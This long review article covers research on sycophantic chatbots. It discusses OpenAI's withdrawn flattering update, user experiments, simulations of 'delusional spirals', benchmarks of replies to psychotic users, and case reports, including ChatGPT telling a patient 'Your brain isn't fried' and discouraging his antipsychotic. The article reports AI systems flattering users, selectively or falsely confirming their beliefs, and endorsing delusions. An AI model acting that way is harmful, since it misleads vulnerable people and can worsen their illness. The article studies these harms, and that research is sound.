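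OpenAI had made several changes at once, including a new training signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Each change had looked useful by itself, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations could sometimes make the problem worse.

OpenAI had only weak warning signs before it released the update. The update did well on the usual automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good test results and user feedback, and later said that this had been the wrong decision.

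OpenAI's account explains how a company can release a sycophantic model while every measure it is watching improves, but not how the model affected users in those few days. Finding that out requires experiments that compare people who talk to a flattering chatbot with similar people who don't.

### Disputes, politics and a number game

People often ask chatbots about quarrels, and the chatbot gets only one side of the story. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, first measured how readily models side with the user. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, choosing only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 51% of cases. Reddit users can be wrong about morals, but a model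 with independent judgement would presumably agree with them more often.

The researchers then ran two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a dispute, imagined themselves as the person in the wrong, and read either a sycophantic reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with a model over eight rounds of messages. A computer assigned them either a model that the researchers had made about as sycophantic as commercial chatbots or one that they had made less sycophantic.

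| Sycophantic compared with non-sycophantic model, on a 7-point scale | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far participants felt they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

In both experiments, the sycophantic model left people more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. This may be partly because it was less likely to mention the other person or suggest how things looked from their side. The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about what had happened.

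People nevertheless rated the flattering model's replies about 9% higher for quality, trusted it more, and were more willing to use it again. This is limited evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title, because Cheng and colleagues measured only what people said they would do after one conversation. The finding about repairing the relationship has the same limitation. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may have been right to refuse to back down.

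For *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence*, Rathje and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on political attitudes with 3,285 participants. Short conversations with a sycophantic chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that disagreed with them had the opposite effect. People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot also rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. The chatbot's one-sided choice of facts made attitudes more extreme, while its validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable.

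If selective facts matter more than praise, a chatbot could mislead people without complimenting them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) tested this in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* with a number game they designed to check a mathematical model of sycophancy. The 557 participants had to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. In each of three rounds, they guessed the rule, rated how likely their guess was to be right, and got another sequence from a chatbot.

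The rule was that all three numbers were even. Most people first guess a narrower rule, such as "the numbers go up by two". If the chatbot then offers 8-10-12, the sequence fits both their guess and the real rule, so they can't tell that their guess is wrong. They could tell from 2-8-14, which fits the real rule but not their guess.

| How the chatbot chose its sequences | Participants who found the rule |
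|---|---|
| At random from a list of even numbers | 29.5% |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% |
| No instructions on sequences, but told to praise the participant | 11.8% |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% |
| No special instructions (ordinary GPT-5.1) | 5.9% |

Participants were five times as likely to find the rule when given random sequences as when using the ordinary chatbot. The ordinary chatbot also raised their confidence about as much as one told to confirm their guesses, even though those guesses were usually wrong. Each new example felt to them like evidence for their guess.

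The results for confidence are less reliable than those for finding the rule. In the random group, 16.1% of people left before giving a final rating, compared with 1.8% of those whose guesses the chatbot confirmed, so the people who remained may not be comparable. The difference between confirming and contradicting people's guesses could also be due to chance. It is odd that people who were contradicted did so much worse than those given random numbers, though three rounds may be too few to recover from being told that a guess is wrong.

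It is also unclear whether the ordinary chatbot was being sycophantic. It may have treated supplying examples that fitted the guess as its task, as a helpful assistant might, though the effect on the participant is the same either way.

### An experiment in which flattering advice moderated people

The experiments so far suggest that sycophantic chatbots push people further in the direction they were already going, as most researchers expect. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found that the chatbot in their experiment brought people closer together. When they described the experiment to 249 experts, 82.3% predicted that the chatbot would drive people apart.

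The experiment had 1,500 participants and used 30 kinds of decision from an earlier study, so that the researchers could not pick ones that suited them. Each participant faced ten of these, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or what the stock market would do. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after chatting with an ordinary AI, or after chatting with one instructed to be more sycophantic.

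The researchers measured the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions:

gap = average choice of those leaning towards more − average choice of those leaning towards less

If people who want to share a lot give $5 on average and people who want to share little give $1, the gap is $4. A chatbot that encouraged each group's existing inclination would widen the gap.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 kinds of decision. Yet chatting with it narrowed the gap by 0.22 SD compared with deciding alone. The narrowing was at least marginally significant in 10 of the 30 decisions, and the gap widened in only one. When a question had a correct answer, people who had chatted with the AI also came 0.12 SD closer to it.

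A biased adviser can still be useful if it tells people something they didn't know. Someone who hears five arguments for their own view and three against it may have already thought of all five but none of the three. Conlon and Schwardmann found more narrowing where the AI stated more facts and where a larger share of its arguments opposed the user's view. They found no sign that flattery made users more receptive to the criticism.

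The more sycophantic AI narrowed the gap between people's choices less than the ordinary one did, leaving those choices about as far apart as if people had decided alone. Making the AI more flattering therefore removed most or all of the benefit of consulting it, but did not detectably make people more extreme.

### What could reconcile the results

Much of the disagreement comes from the studies' different comparison groups. Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic model with a less sycophantic one and had no group without a chatbot, while Conlon and Schwardmann included such a group.

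Suppose that, left alone, bold investors would put 70% of their money into a risky fund and cautious ones 30%, a gap of 40 points. A blunt adviser might narrow the gap to 20 points and a flattering one to 34. The flattering adviser would then leave the two groups 14 points further apart than the blunt one, but 6 points closer together than no adviser. The first comparison matters to a company deciding how to train its model, and the second to someone deciding whether to ask a chatbot or no one.

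The political experiments fit this account. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found that standard models had no effect on political attitudes. The shifts came from chatbots that the researchers had made more sycophantic or more disagreeable.

The comparison also helps explain why two studies seem to disagree about what users like. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic model, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-sycophantic one less useful and less enjoyable. People may want some validation, but no more than ordinary chatbots already give. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found much the same with 398 people, who either discussed policy with a model or got feedback on their emails. They rated a version told to put accuracy first lower on respect and satisfaction than the ordinary model, but they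 rated two versions told to be sycophantic no higher than the ordinary one. The ordinary model was already quite sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing it to accept wrong answers, it was right 59.6% of the time, compared with 81.9% for the version that put accuracy first.

The choice of comparison group can't be the whole explanation, because the tasks differed too. Facts can improve an investment decision, but a chatbot has few facts to offer about a quarrel it knows only from one side. In the number game, the chatbot's examples contained almost no new information. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference in narrowing between factual decisions and moral or subjective ones, though one might expect less narrowing in the moral and subjective ones. But their moral decisions involved sums of money and strangers, which makes them very different from a personal decision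 such as whether to apologise to one's sister.

Experience with AI may also protect people from flattery. Participants who used AI at least once a week moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that regular users expect flattery and discount it. If so, sycophancy would most harm people who take the praise at face value.

People can make moderate choices and still be overconfident about them. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who had chatted with the AI were also more confident that they had made the best decision. Some of that confidence was justified, since their answers to factual questions had improved. But their confidence also rose for subjective decisions, where nobody can check which choice was best. The experiments mostly agree about confidence, although Naveed and Fain found that extra sycophancy had no significant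 effect on how often people changed their opinions. Their study had only about 50 people per version.

None of these trials measured delusions or any other symptom of psychosis. The confidence rating in the number game comes closest, because it resembles the conviction question on the delusion scales. But hardly anyone is emotionally attached to a rule about even numbers, and the median participant finished in 5.4 minutes. Averages can also hide rare harm. If a flattering chatbot helped 1,499 people see both sides of a decision and made one person delusional, Conlon and Schwardmann's method would show that people had become more moderate on average.

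## Theory and simulation of how a chatbot could feed a delusion

Researchers have found safe ways to study how chatbots might feed delusions. Some have worked out mathematically how a chatbot's agreement could turn doubt into certainty. Others have had chatbots talk to scripted or simulated users and rated the replies.

### A rational user and a flattering chatbot

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether a perfectly rational person could become certain of something false by talking to a chatbot that flatters. Their imaginary user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who adjusts each belief by exactly the amount that probability theory requires. In their example, vaccines are safe, but the user's prior (the belief held before seeing any evidence) gives a 50% chance that they are dangerous.

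The conversation lasts 100 rounds, and each round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to their current belief. Someone who is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous says so in 70% of rounds.
2. The chatbot finds two pieces of evidence, such as the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
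3. The chatbot reports one piece of evidence. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whatever report would most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to make the report up. Otherwise it picks a headline at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates their belief, and the next round begins.

The update is easiest to follow in odds, which are the chance that a belief is true divided by the chance that it is false:

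new odds of danger = old odds × (chance of this report if vaccines are dangerous ÷ chance of it if they are safe)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The user assumes that the chatbot is impartial, so they give a report that points to danger a likelihood ratio of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. Their arithmetic is correct, and their only mistake is to treat a report chosen to please them as if the chatbot had picked it at random.

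Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a "catastrophic delusional spiral" if the user ever becomes at least 99% sure of the false belief. A user who starts at 50% reaches that point after receiving 12 more reports of danger than of safety. They simulated 10,000 conversations at each sycophancy rate. Spirals were very rare with an impartial chatbot, but half the users had one when the chatbot flattered them in every round. Even a sycophancy rate of 10% produced more spirals than a rate of zero. A chatbot that made up reports at random also caused some spirals, but fewer, because its errors didn't follow the user's opinions.

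An invented example shows how quickly a chatbot's agreement can strengthen a belief. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that her neighbour is sending her coded messages. She mentions the idea repeatedly, and the chatbot always agrees. Because it would agree whether or not the idea was true, its agreement is not evidence, and her belief should stay at 1%. But she treats each agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, so after n agreements the odds she gives the idea are (1 ÷ 99) × 1.5ⁿ.

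| Agreements | Her belief in the coded messages |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 10 | 37% |
| 15 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Unlike the simulated user, the woman in this example keeps raising an idea she thinks is unlikely. A simulated user who gave an idea a 1% chance would state it in about one round in a hundred, and in the other rounds the chatbot would support the opposite opinion. The simulation therefore better explains how someone torn between two views could be pushed to an extreme than how someone comes to believe an idea that first struck them as absurd. Real people may return to an idea because it frightens or excites them, which the simulation does not model.

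### True statements and forewarned users

Chandra and colleagues then tested a chatbot that could report only real headlines but chose which of the two to mention. It caused fewer spirals, though still more than an impartial chatbot did.

This happens because the chatbot flatters by selecting a headline that supports the user's view. At least one of the two headlines points to danger 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), so a user who says that vaccines are dangerous will hear a true report of danger in 64% of those rounds. With an impartial chatbot, the figure would be 40%. The user mistakes a biased sample of accurate reports for a fair one.

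A truthful chatbot has less power than one that can lie, because it can't report danger when both headlines point to safety. When the user says that vaccines are safe, a truthful chatbot that always flatters reports danger only if both headlines point to danger, which happens 16% of the time. These figures imply that such a chatbot will, on average, strengthen the false belief only in users who are already more than about 71% sure of it. For a chatbot that can lie, the threshold is 50%.

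Warning the user also helped, making spirals much rarer at every sycophancy rate. The warned user knows how a flattering chatbot chooses its reports, but has to estimate from the replies how often this one flatters. When the chatbot flattered in 10% to 50% of rounds, spirals were still more common than with an impartial one. Above that range, the flattery became obvious and the user stopped trusting the replies. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment with real people, warning them that ChatGPT was biased similarly weakened its effect without removing it.

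Unexpectedly, combining the two remedies worked less well than warning users alone. Forewarned users were more likely to spiral with a flattering chatbot that told only the truth than with one that made things up, probably because carefully chosen facts are hard to tell from ordinary ones. The most dangerous chatbot for a wary user may be one that flatters some of the time and never lies.

Chandra and colleagues cite a study that found sycophancy rates of 50% to 70% in real chatbots. That range probably overstates how often chatbots are sycophantic in a harmful way. According to Batista and Griffiths, 58.2% of responses to medical and mathematical questions in the same research were classed as sycophantic, but the models switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one in only 14.7% of cases. Even 14.7% is above the 10% rate that was enough to increase delusional spirals in the simulation.

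### What the mathematics assumes

Batista and Griffiths, who tested their theory with a number game, start from different assumptions and reach a different conclusion. They imagine a chatbot that gives examples typical of whatever the user already believes. They proved that, averaged over many users, this leaves each belief as common as before. But each user becomes surer of their starting guess. If that is right, flattery mainly makes people more certain of false beliefs rather than spreading them to more people.

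Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026), in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, assume that people tend to drift back towards their usual view when left alone. In the simplest case, where the user has no initial leaning towards either view, their equation is:

rate of change of H = aH − 2r sinh(H)

H is the logarithm of the odds of the false belief, so it is zero when the user is undecided. r measures how readily the user moves between the two views, and a is the strength of the feedback, the product of how strongly the chatbot echoes the user and how much the user enjoys flattery. When H is small, sinh(H) is almost equal to H, so the right-hand side is roughly (a − 2r)H. A slight suspicion therefore fades if a is less than 2r. If a is greater, the suspicion grows until it settles at a high level of conviction, and only strong outside evidence can dislodge it.

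This equation implies that flattery is harmless below a threshold, while in the simulation by Chandra and colleagues even a little flattery does some harm. The two models also differ on warnings. Ghosh and colleagues assume that an informed user doesn't care for flattery, which makes a close to zero and protects the user by definition. Nobody has measured a or r in real people, so the equations can't settle either disagreement.

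The word "cause" in the title of Chandra and colleagues' paper is justified only inside their simulation, where they could switch flattery on and off. They argue that people can resist no better than an ideal Bayesian reasoner, so if the ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people must be too. But the simulated user hears only from the chatbot and takes every report into account. Real people also hear from friends and newspapers, and they can be stubborn. In the quiz experiment, some people followed Claude less as the quiz went on. So people may be harder to mislead than an ideal reasoner even if they are worse at weighing evidence.

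The simulated belief also responds to contrary evidence, whereas a delusion is fixed. An ideal Bayesian who is 99% sure that vaccines are dangerous would return to near 50% after about a dozen more reports of safety than of danger. At most, the simulation explains how someone could become certain of something false, but not why they would stay certain when their family showed them they were wrong, or why they would stop sleeping.

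### Psychiatric hypotheses

Psychiatrists pay more attention to the person's condition. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism based partly on the older idea of folie à deux, in which two people in close contact come to share a delusion. In the kind of spiral that Østergaard described, a chatbot takes the place of the second person and may also invent facts that support the user's idea. A friend or doctor might interrupt the spiral by doubting the idea, but a flattering chatbot rarely does.

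The other idea is that stress brings on psychosis in people who are vulnerable to it. Someone who is lonely, under pressure and chatting through the night is losing sleep and human company. On this account, even a chatbot that never flattered could harm a vulnerable person by keeping them awake.

Olisaeloka and colleagues suggest that the process often starts with ordinary use for work or study. The chatbot is helpful, so the user moves on to personal or philosophical subjects, starts to treat it as a sentient being, and confides ideas they might hide from other people. Eventually they may find deep personal meaning in neutral or random things, which psychiatrists call aberrant salience.

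They consider it equally plausible that the illness comes first. Someone becoming psychotic may chat with an AI for hours because they are unwell, and the chatting may then make them worse. All these processes could happen in the same person, but they call for different remedies. A chatbot that disagreed more might prevent a shared delusion, while reminders to take a break and go to bed would do more for someone short of sleep.

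### What a scripted user can show

Most tests of how chatbots respond to delusions script the user's messages in advance, so every chatbot gets the same messages whatever it replies. This makes chatbots easy to compare, but the tests can't show how the replies would change a user's beliefs. Even if a reply would have talked a real person out of a suspicion, the next scripted message still expresses more suspicion.

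These tests therefore measure what a chatbot writes, not what a person comes to believe. The researchers have to assume that the replies they give low scores are the ones that do harm. That assumption is reasonable when a chatbot tells someone they are the messiah. It is less clearly reasonable when a reply keeps the person talking without confirming or denying a strange belief, since a blunt correction might only drive them away.

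### Single messages and short scripts

The simplest of these tests is *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, which Elaine Shen and colleagues published in *JAMA Psychiatry* in March 2026. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychotic symptoms might send, based on an interview that clinicians use to assess the risk of psychosis, and matched each with an ordinary message of similar length and wording. On 28 and 29 August 2025, they sent all 158 messages to three versions of ChatGPT. Clinicians rated each reply as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it.

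| Version of ChatGPT | Odds of a worse rating for psychotic messages, compared with ordinary ones | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto (paid) | 9 times | 4 to 21 |
| GPT-4o (paid) | 14 times | 6 to 37 |
| Free version | 43 times | 18 to 113 |

Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Auto gave less appropriate responses to psychotic messages "at nine times the rate" for ordinary ones, but nine is the ratio of the odds. If 10% of replies to ordinary messages were poor, nine times the odds would mean that 50% of replies to psychotic messages were poor, which is five times the rate.

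GPT-5 did better than the free version, but the study doesn't show that it did better than GPT-4o, because the two models' intervals overlap so much. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the two were statistically the same. With 79 messages of each kind, the study could have missed a real difference. Grandiose or disorganised messages got worse replies than messages expressing other delusions. A chatbot may respond better to someone who fears being poisoned than to someone with a grandiose plan.

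*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) tested eight chatbots on 16 scripted conversations of 12 messages each, because a single message can't show what happens as a conversation develops. The user begins with loneliness or curiosity, develops a delusion, and finally asks for help with something dangerous. The user states the delusion and the plan openly in half the scripts and disguises them as ordinary requests in the rest. Another language model scored the chatbots' replies.

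| Model | Confirming the delusion (0 = challenges it, 2 = endorses it) | Helping with the harmful plan (0 = refuses, 2 = complies) | Suggestions to seek help, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 4.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 3.75 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.26 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.34 | 1.18 | 0.69 |

The average score for confirming the delusion was 0.91, where 1 means that the chatbot carried on without confirming or denying the belief. Au Yeung and colleagues interpret this average as a strong tendency to keep delusions going rather than challenge them, but the scores varied widely. Their mean and standard deviation (0.88) imply that about 44% of replies challenged the delusion, 22% were neutral and 35% endorsed it. The problem was more that some chatbots endorsed delusions often while others seldom did than that chatbots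 in general gave in.

As a group, the chatbots confirmed more delusions and suggested help less often when the scripts were disguised. This matters because many people in the early stages of psychosis would not describe their ideas as delusions.

### Thirty days of growing suspicion

*How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues, 2026) used a much slower script, in which a stressed, isolated man sends one message a day for 30 days. On the first day he asks whether companies track people's data. By the tenth he asks whether someone is targeting him personally, and then begins to suspect that his friends, colleagues and family are under the same influence. The team sent the script to 15 models in late 2025, and four trained psychology students rated how far each reply treated the messages as signs of a mental health problem.

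| Model | First day it treated the messages as a possible mental health problem | Days on which it advised him to use the chatbot less or stop |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6 | 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 7 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 14 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 21 | 9 |
| GPT-4o | 22 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash | Never | 0 |

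Sterna and colleagues describe four ways a chatbot could do harm. Claude Haiku 4.5 treated the man as ill too early and sent him away before exploring what was wrong. The GPT-5.1 models eventually recognised the problem but never advised him to step back from the chatbot, although it had become part of his delusion. A larger group, including GPT-4o, recognised the problem only after weeks. The last four models in the table never settled on the view that there was a problem, and they became more supportive as he got worse.

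Claude Sonnet 4 was in that last group even though it had the best scores in *The Psychogenic Machine*. It seems to have resisted delusions that developed within 12 messages but missed one that developed over 30. The two tests also differed in subject and scoring, and chance may have contributed because each model went through the 30-day script only once. Still, a good score on a short test is weak evidence of how a chatbot will respond to a user's slow decline.

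The difference between recognising a problem early and recognising it too early is also small. Claude Haiku 4.5 raised the possibility of a mental health problem on day 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 on day 5, yet only Haiku appears on the list of harms. On day 3 the man had written that he was sleeping badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, which many healthy people might say. The test included no healthy user worried about privacy, so it can't show how often the quickest models would raise false alarms.

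### Simulated users who respond

A language model can instead play the user and react to what the chatbot writes. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K2 played someone drawn to conspiracy theories, grand ideas or pseudoscience. The chatbot replied 20 times in each of the 56 conversations.

Kirgis's team wanted to know whether the usual way of testing gives realistic results. Most researchers send messages to a model through its developer interface, whereas most people use the app or website. The team tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 through both the developer interface and the ChatGPT website, where they copied in every message by hand. Research assistants then rated each reply for good behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help, and for bad behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing delusions.

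On the website, GPT-4o showed three times as much bad behaviour as GPT-5. Through the developer interface, GPT-4o behaved nearly twice as badly as it did on the website and suggested outside help far less often, while GPT-5 behaved somewhat better than on the website. Tests through the developer interface would therefore have exaggerated the difference between the two models.

The date of the test mattered even more. In August 2025, an earlier project found about ten times as much bad behaviour as good from GPT-5 through the developer interface. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the test in early October under the same model name, good behaviour outweighed bad by a similar margin. OpenAI can evidently change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its name. This might help explain why Shen's team found no clear difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5 in late August, though their use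 of single messages could also be a reason.

Even on the website, GPT-5 flattered the user nearly once per reply. In one conversation it urged the simulated user to get help until the user agreed to call a crisis line. The user then described riding in an ambulance and arriving at the hospital, and GPT-5 responded encouragingly without mentioning how odd it was that the user was apparently still typing. The comparison used only 14 conversations for each combination of model and interface, and the research assistants agreed only moderately in their ratings (a correlation of 0.41).

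*AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) based its simulated users on real people. The researchers collected posts by 1,166 Reddit users who wrote often in forums about paranoia, hearing voices and feeling unreal, and matched these users with others who wrote about subjects such as cooking and engineering. A small version of GPT-5 imitated each person's style from five posts and chatted with GPT-5, Llama 8B or Qwen 8B for 34 turns. A separate program rated, from 0 to 1, how much each message resembled posts from the first group's forums.

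With all three chatbots, this score rose by about 0.02 per turn for simulated users based on the first group, while for the others it fell by about 0.01. Language questioning whether reality is fake increased fastest.

These results don't show that the chatbots caused the rise, because both kinds of user being compared talked to a chatbot. A language model told to imitate someone who writes about paranoia might drift further in that direction whatever the chatbot replied. The score is also a loose measure of delusion, because people can feel detached from reality while knowing that the feeling isn't true.

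A second experiment gives better evidence that the chatbot's replies affect what simulated users write next. When Shimgekar and colleagues told the chatbots the current score before each reply, the chatbots became more cautious, and the simulated users' scores fell by about 0.02 per turn instead of rising. It is unknown whether the replies would affect a person in the same way, because simulated users may be much easier to steer. *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026) tries to make simulated users more realistic by modelling how psychological factors interact, using data from 516 psychotherapy cases.

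### Replaying real conversations to newer models

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) uses real conversations instead of an invented user. The conversations came from 18 people who said that chatbots had harmed them psychologically, and were taken from *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). The team selected 589 extracts of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot, most often GPT-4o, had behaved badly or had discouraged harm. They gave newer models each extract up to a user message and had them write the next reply. GPT-5.1 then checked each reply for behaviours such as endorsing a delusion.

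| Model | Replies that endorsed a delusion | Replies that discouraged self-harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots | 85.4% | 28.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 18.5% | 16.6% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 20.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.2% | 28.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.8% | 25.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 37.4% |
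| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 37.4% |

The two columns come from different extracts, chosen because they contained the behaviour in question, so the percentages don't measure how often it occurs in everyday use. This selection also explains much of the gap between the original chatbots and the rest. Most of the original conversations were with GPT-4o, and it endorsed far fewer delusions when it was rerun on them, because the team had picked the ones that went worst the first time. Newer models should therefore be compared with the second GPT-4o figure. Even that comparison may be slightly unfair to GPT-4o, since it was already known to handle many of the extracts badly.

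OpenAI's models improved greatly from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, but the older GPT-4 Turbo had endorsed only half as many delusions as GPT-4o. The version of GPT-4o tested dates from November 2024, so its score can't be due to the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but among Google's smaller Flash-Lite models the newer one did worse (61.9% compared with 47.7%). The three Claude models had similar scores for endorsing delusions, and the largest and newest did no better than the smallest.

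Other tests also favour some newer models. 404 Media reports on a 116-turn experiment with a simulated user who believed the world was a computer simulation. GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were the riskiest models, while the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were safer. In the 30-day script, the three Claude 4.5 models detected the problem at least two weeks sooner than any earlier Claude model. So the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic generally do better than those of 2024 and early 2025, but a recent release date doesn't guarantee a better result. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 are the newest models in any of these tests, and later ones may behave differently.

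Even GPT-5.4's scores may be too favourable, because the main test used short extracts. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages from the same conversations, the share of replies in which GPT-5.4 failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. It also produced more delusional content as the history got longer. This was partly because the longer history contained more bad replies for it to continue, but length had an effect even after the team accounted for that. The test also left out the memory of past conversations that many chatbots now have, and a real delusional spiral can run to thousands of messages.

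## Case reports, first-hand accounts and lawsuits

Tests with scripted or simulated users show how chatbots reply to delusions, but they can't show what happens to real people. The first information about that has come from doctors' reports on single patients, people's accounts of harm to themselves or a relative, and lawsuits.

### Four patients

A doctor can check a patient's medical history, test for drugs, talk to the family and sometimes read the patient's chatbot conversations. Doctors in four published cases varied a good deal in how much of this they could do.

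| Patient | Other possible causes of the illness | Evidence of what the chatbot wrote |
|---|---|---|
| Woman of 26 who believed she could talk to her dead brother | Lost sleep, a prescribed stimulant, a mood disorder, a tendency to magical thinking | Doctors read her chat logs |
| Man in his 30s who believed his brain had been perfected | Psilocybin, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol, almost no sleep, debt, bereavement | Doctors read a transcript of one long conversation |
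| Girl of 13 with grandiose delusions who heard her ancestors' voices | Bipolar disorder, a family history of mood disorder, a probable virus, insomnia, caffeine, past bullying | Her parents found thousands of messages |
| Man of 19 who believed he was receiving coded messages | Psychosis that began before his heavy chatbot use | Unclear |

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes the 26-year-old, a medical professional who had worked with language models and understood them well. She started using GPT-4o after a 36-hour sleep deficit from being on call. Along with everyday questions, she asked whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

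During another sleepless night, she gave the chatbot details about him and told it to use "magical realism energy". ChatGPT warned her that it could never replace him, but it also listed traces he had left online and said tools for digital resurrection were emerging. As she became more convinced, it told her, "You're not crazy. You're not stuck. You're at the edge of something." Several hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital. Doctors stopped her stimulant and gave her antipsychotic drugs. She went home a week later, no longer delusional.

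The logs show that she first lost sleep, then raised the idea about her brother, which the chatbot encouraged as her conviction grew. Pierre and colleagues conclude that the chatbot helped the delusion form and was not just its subject.

Her relapse three months later suggests that she might have become ill the first time even without the chatbot's flattery. Her psychiatrist had stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, she had gone back to long conversations with ChatGPT, and she had lost sleep again while travelling. The delusion about her brother returned, although she was by then using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". Pierre and colleagues say this episode arose largely without the chatbot's encouragement. That doesn't prove she would have become ill the first time without the flattery, because a delusion may return more easily than it forms.

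### The patient who turned down his medicine

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, by the London psychiatrists Sachin Shah and Hamilton Morrin, describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history. After taking several drugs at a recreational event, he slept for a total of about five hours over six nights and talked at length with GPT-4o about what the experience meant. He came to believe that his brain was linked with AI and that scientists should therefore study it.

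The transcript starts after the event and ends while he was in the emergency department waiting to be detained. ChatGPT sensibly told him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. But most of what it wrote supported his beliefs, including the line "Your brain isn't fried. It's finally unboxed." When he asked what mania was, it replied that mania usually involves a loss of insight and presented his question as a sign of strength. This was poor reasoning, since someone who wonders whether they are manic can still be manic.

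ChatGPT also discouraged him from taking olanzapine, the antipsychotic that doctors had just prescribed. He declined it and told them that a chatbot's advice had influenced him. This is the best-documented harm in the four cases, because the advice is in the transcript, the refusal is in the medical record, and the patient connected the two. He may also have had other reasons. Weeks later, after agreeing to restrict his chatbot use, he refused olanzapine again, and he recovered without it.

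Shah and Morrin think the drugs were the more likely cause of the illness. The hospital's care plan included "no ChatGPT", and the patient improved over the next two weeks. But he was also sleeping, taking medication and staying off drugs, so his improvement is weak evidence about the chatbot's role. Shah and Morrin also had only one conversation to read, and he may have asked for supportive answers in another. When he later gave a different model the same prompt, it suggested that he talk to a doctor. He called the episode a "drug, music, AI, spiritual psychosis", and probably no one can list the causes more accurately.

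### A 13-year-old and a 19-year-old

In *Digital Echo Chambers*, Aquilina (2026) describes a girl whose parents took her to a London emergency department after a week of cold symptoms, confusion and no sleep. She had a mild fever and a fast heartbeat. Doctors looked for a physical cause and found none.

Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages she had sent to a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her, falsely, that someone she liked returned her feelings. When she asked about past lives, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later said she used to stay up five hours at night talking to it.

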